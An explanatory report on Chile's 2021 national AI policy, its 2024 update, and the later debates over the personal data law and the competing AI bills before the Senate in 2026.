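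Chile also does well on data by regional standards. In the 2025 edition of ILIA, it scored highest for data availability, with 66 points, while 15 of the 19 countries then in the index scored below 50. But Corvalán (2026), in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*, reports large gaps with countries in Europe and Asia in infrastructure, research and AI adoption.

CENIA compiles the index with the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC). The executive summary of the previous edition, ECLAC (2025), lists Soto, Duran and two colleagues from CENIA among its coordinators. One of those colleagues, Antonia Moreno, is both the index's executive secretary and CENIA's head of public advocacy, according to Cooperativa's *Vanguardia chilena en IA bajo examen* (2026). A Chilean research centre therefore helps decide how to rank Chile, and its own work may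 well add to the country's score.

This is no evidence of cheating. ECLAC is a separate body, and the index reports Chilean weaknesses that it could have played down, including the shortage of chips. Any bias is more likely to be in the choice of what to measure. The index's three dimensions (enabling factors; research, development and adoption; and governance) are close to the three axes of the 2021 policy, which Soto helped to draft. A country that organised its efforts under similar headings could be expected to do well in the index.

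Even a neutral index could not show that the policy put Chile in first place, because the first edition appeared after the policy and there is no earlier score to compare. Chile already had unusually good internet access for the region, and a different index had ranked it second in Latin America in 2020. Its universities, relative wealth and private investment would have helped it even without a policy. To find out what the policy added, researchers would have to study particular measures, such as a scholarship or a training course, and compare the people or companies that benefited with similar ones that didn't.

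## Ethics, regulation and governance, from the 2021 policy to later law

The third axis of the 2021 policy covers ethics, law and socioeconomic effects. It depends more on rules, whereas talent, computers and data mostly require money. The science ministry could make few of these rules itself, because a decree can set goals for public bodies, but Congress must pass a statute to impose new duties and fines on companies. In this part of the policy, the ministry therefore promised to study problems, publish guidance and support bills.

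### The six topics

The policy text in Diario Oficial has six topics under this axis.

| Topic | Main commitment |
|---|---|
| Ethics and regulation | Review the laws on fundamental rights, design an "agile" institution for AI and promote algorithmic transparency |
| Work | Forecast which jobs are most at risk and help workers move to new ones |
| Consumers | Work with suppliers to make AI in online commerce transparent and fair |
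| Intellectual property | Join international talks and find out whether Chile's rules help or hinder AI |
| Cybersecurity | Include AI in the next cybersecurity and cyberdefence policies and support two related bills |
| Gender | Raise women's participation in AI to at least the OECD average and check systems for discrimination |

The topic of work shows why so many of the commitments were studies. The ministry had forecasts that were hard to reconcile. In one, the average probability of automation in Chile was 42% to 52%, among the highest in the OECD. In another, PwC predicted that automation would affect about 1% of jobs early in the 2020s, 13% by the end of the decade and 28% by the end of the 2030s. The ministry planned to strengthen the state's labour observatory to give workers better information about where to look for jobs. This was sensible because the ministry had evidence that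 people who lose a job to automation often take another that is just as exposed. It also promised to change labour law, but only after studying whether the existing law was adequate.

The cybersecurity commitments were more concrete because the ministry named two bills it would support. The computer crime bill was already before Congress and became law in 2022. The framework bill on cybersecurity reached Congress only in March 2022 and became law in 2024. Congress might well have passed both without the AI policy.

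On gender, the ministry went beyond studies and advice, proposing affirmative measures such as quotas or tie-breaking rules in favour of women, who made up only about a quarter of enrolments in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. It also wanted developers to break their data down into many groups, which makes it easier to notice when a system works badly for one of them. The ministry acknowledged that such detailed data could endanger people's privacy.

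### Algorithmic transparency

Algorithmic transparency means telling people how a decision-making algorithm works and what data it uses. According to the ministry, public bodies had to give this information clearly and in good time, including the data used to train a system. They also had to check their algorithms and databases for bias and reduce the risks to privacy and equal treatment.

This is some of the strictest language in the axis, but its legal basis was narrow. The ministry tied disclosure to the right of access in Law 19.628, the 1999 data protection law, which lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them. A family refused a benefit could use this right to check whether the welfare office had the correct income for them, but not to find out how much weight the algorithm gave to income.

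Companies would receive only recommendations, which the ministry might try out in high-risk areas. Even for the state, the plan was to write "standards and recommendations" for critical applications. The ministry did not list these applications, set a date or name anyone citizens could complain to.

The policy also did not make clear who the explanations were for. Its glossary defines explainability as methods that allow experts to understand an AI system's results, but in the passage on consumers, the ministry wanted language that someone with no knowledge of information technology could follow. An engineer may need to know the weight of every variable, while a rejected applicant mainly wants to know what to change before applying again.

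*Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (Ministerio de Ciencia, 2025), the decree containing the 2024 update, lists practical work that followed, including a circular on the use of AI in public bodies and Algoritmos Éticos ("ethical algorithms"), a project at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez with funding from ANID and the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation laboratory. The university produced guides and tools and ran trials with nine public and private organisations. These organisations took part voluntarily, so we can learn little from the trials about how to get information from a reluctant body.

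### An agile institution

The ministry thought that uncertainty about the rules was holding back research and the adoption of AI. But it did not want to remove the uncertainty with a detailed law. It argued that statutes are rigid while AI changes quickly, so Chile needed a flexible legal framework and should avoid overregulating the field. Its answer was an agile institution that would:

- set out the requirements for responsible use of AI
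- give technical advice to the regulators of particular sectors
- agree on good practices with companies
- write guidance based on pilot projects and experience abroad
- explore regulatory sandboxes for certain applications.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new technology under supervision, with relaxed or adapted rules. A health insurer, for example, might test an AI claims-handling system with a few hundred volunteers, while the regulator monitored the results and could stop the trial. Both would learn from the trial before anyone wrote a general rule. The ministry did not develop the idea much further. The glossary defines a sandbox only in the programming sense, as an isolated environment often used for security.

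The ministry also left open where the institution would sit, how many people it would employ and what would happen to a company that ignored its requirements. Guidance that officials keep revising is also somewhat at odds with the aim of regulatory certainty, because a company can't rely on it for long.

Events soon gave some support to the argument for flexibility. The OECD definition in the 2021 policy covered only predictions, recommendations and decisions. ChatGPT came out a year after the policy's launch, and for the 2024 update the government adopted a newer OECD definition that adds "content". A strict law based on the first definition might have failed to cover systems that generate text or images. But legislators usually solve this problem by putting the main duties in the statute and letting a regulator update the technical details.

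The main argument against the light approach is that advice works best on organisations that already want to behave well. The ministry warned about the misuse of biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition, but did not propose banning any use of it. Its plan included no regulator with the power to inspect AI systems and no new fines. Existing laws still applied, so using an algorithm did not make it legal for a company to discriminate. But people can complain about discrimination only if they notice it, which is hard when they see only their own result.

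### An automated refusal

The ministry mentioned automated decisions on whether to let a consumer sign up for a service. For example, an AI system might score a woman's online application for a mobile phone contract, and the company might refuse it within seconds without giving a reason.

If the company had followed the policy, it would have told her in plain language that it used AI, why it processed her data and how it reached the decision. It would also have had internal checks to catch and correct unlawful decisions, such as a refusal because of her sex or religion.

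However, the ministry promised only to work with suppliers towards this. The day after the decree came out, the company could still have refused her in the same way. She could have asked for her data under Law 19.628, or complained to the consumer agency if she suspected discrimination, but both options existed before the decree. The agile institution might have helped indirectly, for instance by showing the consumer agency how to test the company's system with pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's sex.

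The new personal data law, Law 21.719, would help her much more. Congress passed it in 2024, after the ministry had promised in the policy to advance the reform. It gives people the right to object to fully automated decisions that affect them significantly. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but even then she could ask for an explanation, human intervention and a review. The law also creates an agency that can fine companies.

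Congress originally set the law to take effect at the beginning of December 2026. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) reports that in October the Senate's constitution committee unanimously backed the idea of a one-year delay. The bill would give companies and public bodies more time to adapt and the agency more time to write its rules, without changing the duties. It would also enlarge the agency's council from three members to five. The vote was an early step and left Congress about six weeks to finish the bill. If Congress finished in time, the applicant must wait until December 2027 for her new rights; otherwise, she has had them since the start of December 2026.

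### Oversight by ministers

The government put an existing body, the Interministerial Committee for Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation, in charge of carrying out the policy. This was practical because the science ministry was new and small and could not give orders to the labour or economy ministry, but the committee could bring ministers together.

It also made accountability weak. The ministers were to oversee work by their own ministries, and they all answered to the president. Where an initiative had no confirmed owner, the committee had nobody to hold responsible, and the ministers left office in March 2022.

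One result is that nobody could easily measure progress. In the 2024 update, the government acknowledged that there were still few reliable data on AI adoption in Chile, which made it harder to design good policy. It said the 2021 policy had helped develop indicators, but that the problem was far from solved.

UNESCO assessed Chile in 2023 using its Readiness Assessment Methodology. The methodology's questions cover a country's laws, institutions, economy, education and infrastructure, and measure how prepared the country is to follow UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. Member states adopted the recommendation in November 2021, just after Couve launched the policy, so the ministry could quote only a draft.

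UNESCO carried out the assessment between June and September 2023 and published the results in October. Chile did well on connectivity, with at least a 3G network covering 98% of the population, and it had 15 data centres. This kind of assessment is useful for finding missing laws or equipment shortages, but it can't establish whether a particular welfare office or hospital treats people fairly when it uses an algorithm.

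### Etcheverry and the 2024 update

Aisén Etcheverry, a member of the 2021 expert committee, became Boric's science minister in March 2023 and was the most direct link between the two governments. She recalled the experts that year, asking many of them to review their own work. Their knowledge of the policy must have saved time, but they may have been reluctant to replace large parts of it. UNESCO's workshops, a Senate report and an online consultation brought in other opinions.

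In May 2024, the government presented the update and a new action plan with 177 actions for 14 ministries. The update kept the three axes, the 2031 deadline and most of the goals on talent and data. The largest changes were to the objective, the principles and the third axis, which was also the subject of the consultation.

| Part | 2021 policy | 2024 update |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Put Chile at the forefront of AI | Promote ethical and responsible development and use of AI |
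| Principles | Four | Three, the first with seven guidelines |
| Third axis | Ethics, law and socioeconomic effects | Governance and ethics |
| Regulation | Flexible framework, agile institution, possible sandboxes | Comprehensive framework with minimum requirements |
| Climate | Under development and adoption | Under governance and ethics |
| Chile's path | Not necessarily that of northern countries | One that takes account of Chile and Latin America |

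The seven guidelines closely match the requirements for trustworthy AI that a European Union expert group published in 2019. Unlike the 2021 policy, they include human oversight of AI systems and list accountability as a separate item. They also cover the applicant's case better, since under them people should know when they are dealing with AI and how it reached its result. As the ministry had in 2021, the government promised only to promote its guidelines.

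The passage on regulation no longer warns against overregulation or mentions sandboxes. It includes a plan for ethical and transparency requirements in public procurement, and guidance on procurement followed in 2026. Procurement could be a quick way to create binding rules, because a public body can write them into a contract without waiting for Congress. With guidance alone, however, each public body decides whether to do so.

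### The AI bill

Boric's government sent an AI bill to Congress in the same month as it presented the update. Congress combined it with a bill that deputies had introduced in 2023. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*, it takes its inspiration from the European Union's AI law, so the more harm a system can do, the more duties fall on those who develop or use it. There are four levels:

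- **Unacceptable risk.** The bill would ban social scoring, manipulation that causes harm and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric recognition in public places.
- **High risk.** Strict limits and extra duties would apply to systems in areas such as education, employment, health and public order.
- **Limited risk.** Providers would have lighter duties, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with AI.
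- **No evident risk.** This covers the remaining systems.

A public authority would supervise compliance, audit high-risk systems and impose fines. La Tribuna's *Chile avanza hacia una ley que podría prohibir usos* (2026) also puts the maximum fine at 20,000 UTM, a Chilean tax unit. That is about 1.46 billion pesos, or 1.4 million dollars, at the December 2026 value. A fine of that size would hurt a Chilean start-up far more than a global technology company.

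The bill would therefore add the regulator, bans and sanctions that the 2021 policy lacked. It might help the woman who wanted a phone contract less, because consumer services are not among the areas that CNN Chile lists for stricter rules. She would probably still depend mostly on the data law.

The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill and sent it to the Senate. In early November 2026, the committee on future challenges, which had called for an AI strategy in 2019, unanimously approved the idea of legislating. It had waited for a replacement text from President Kast's government, but none had arrived. The vote cleared the bill for debate by the full Senate, and the committee set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments. The government filed its replacement that day. In early December 2026, Chile still had no general AI law, and senators had two very different texts to consider.

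### The government's replacement text

The Kast government has kept the policy and used it as a basis for its agreement with OpenAI, but wants a different law. In T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, calls Boric's bill "incongruous" and objects to its European emphasis on preventing risks and banning uses. She prefers the examples of the United States and Singapore, which she associates with encouraging investment and innovation.

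Lincolao developed the argument in an interview with Gómez (2026), *Ximena Lincolao*, calling the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma and saying that fear paralyses people. She wanted a flexible framework law. She was less optimistic about work than the 2021 ministry, which had expected AI to create many more new roles. She accepted that AI would increase unemployment and relied on training to deal with it. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) adds that her text would drop the risk categories. She considered a country that only observes "a passenger", so she wanted to allow experimentation at every level.

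Within the government, the finance ministry, the General Secretariat of the Presidency and the president's advisers also raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to Lincolao's draft, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). T13's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026) reports that the finance ministry rejected 100% accelerated depreciation, a tax benefit that would let technology companies deduct the cost of their investments much sooner.

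Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe the text that the government finally filed. It would let people and companies develop and use AI without prior authorisation. It concentrates on the state and leaves sanctions to general and sector-specific laws. This is close to the approach of 2021, when the ministry also asked more of public bodies than of companies and relied on existing regulators. But the government now wants to put flexibility into a statute, the kind of rule the 2021 ministry had considered too rigid.

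Critics had started to object before the government filed it. Experts interviewed in Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026) warned that it would be hard to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. A column in El Mostrador, *El Gobierno ya eligió su camino en la IA* (2026), accepted that the government could choose faster adoption and lighter rules, but asked it to state the limits, a question the 2021 ministry had also left open. Gandolfi, in *Ley de IA en Chile* (2026), was more worried that Chile would regulate too late. He thought the debate should be about how to protect people while the country develops its own AI, rather than whether to speed the technology up or restrict it.

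Relying on other laws for sanctions can work if those laws are in force and enforced. For many decisions about individuals, the most important of these is the personal data law, which Congress may have delayed until December 2027. If it did, and the replacement text passed before then, Chile would have a law protecting the freedom to innovate while people still could not use their new rights against automated decisions.

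Intellectual property is also unsettled. In 2021, the ministry did not know whether Chile's rules helped or hindered AI and promised to find out. El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, promised a third version of an article on the subject in a large economic reform, and that members of the Senate's finance committee doubted it belonged there. Olmos and Rivera report that the government's December text leaves Congress to debate the use of protected works and the tax incentives.
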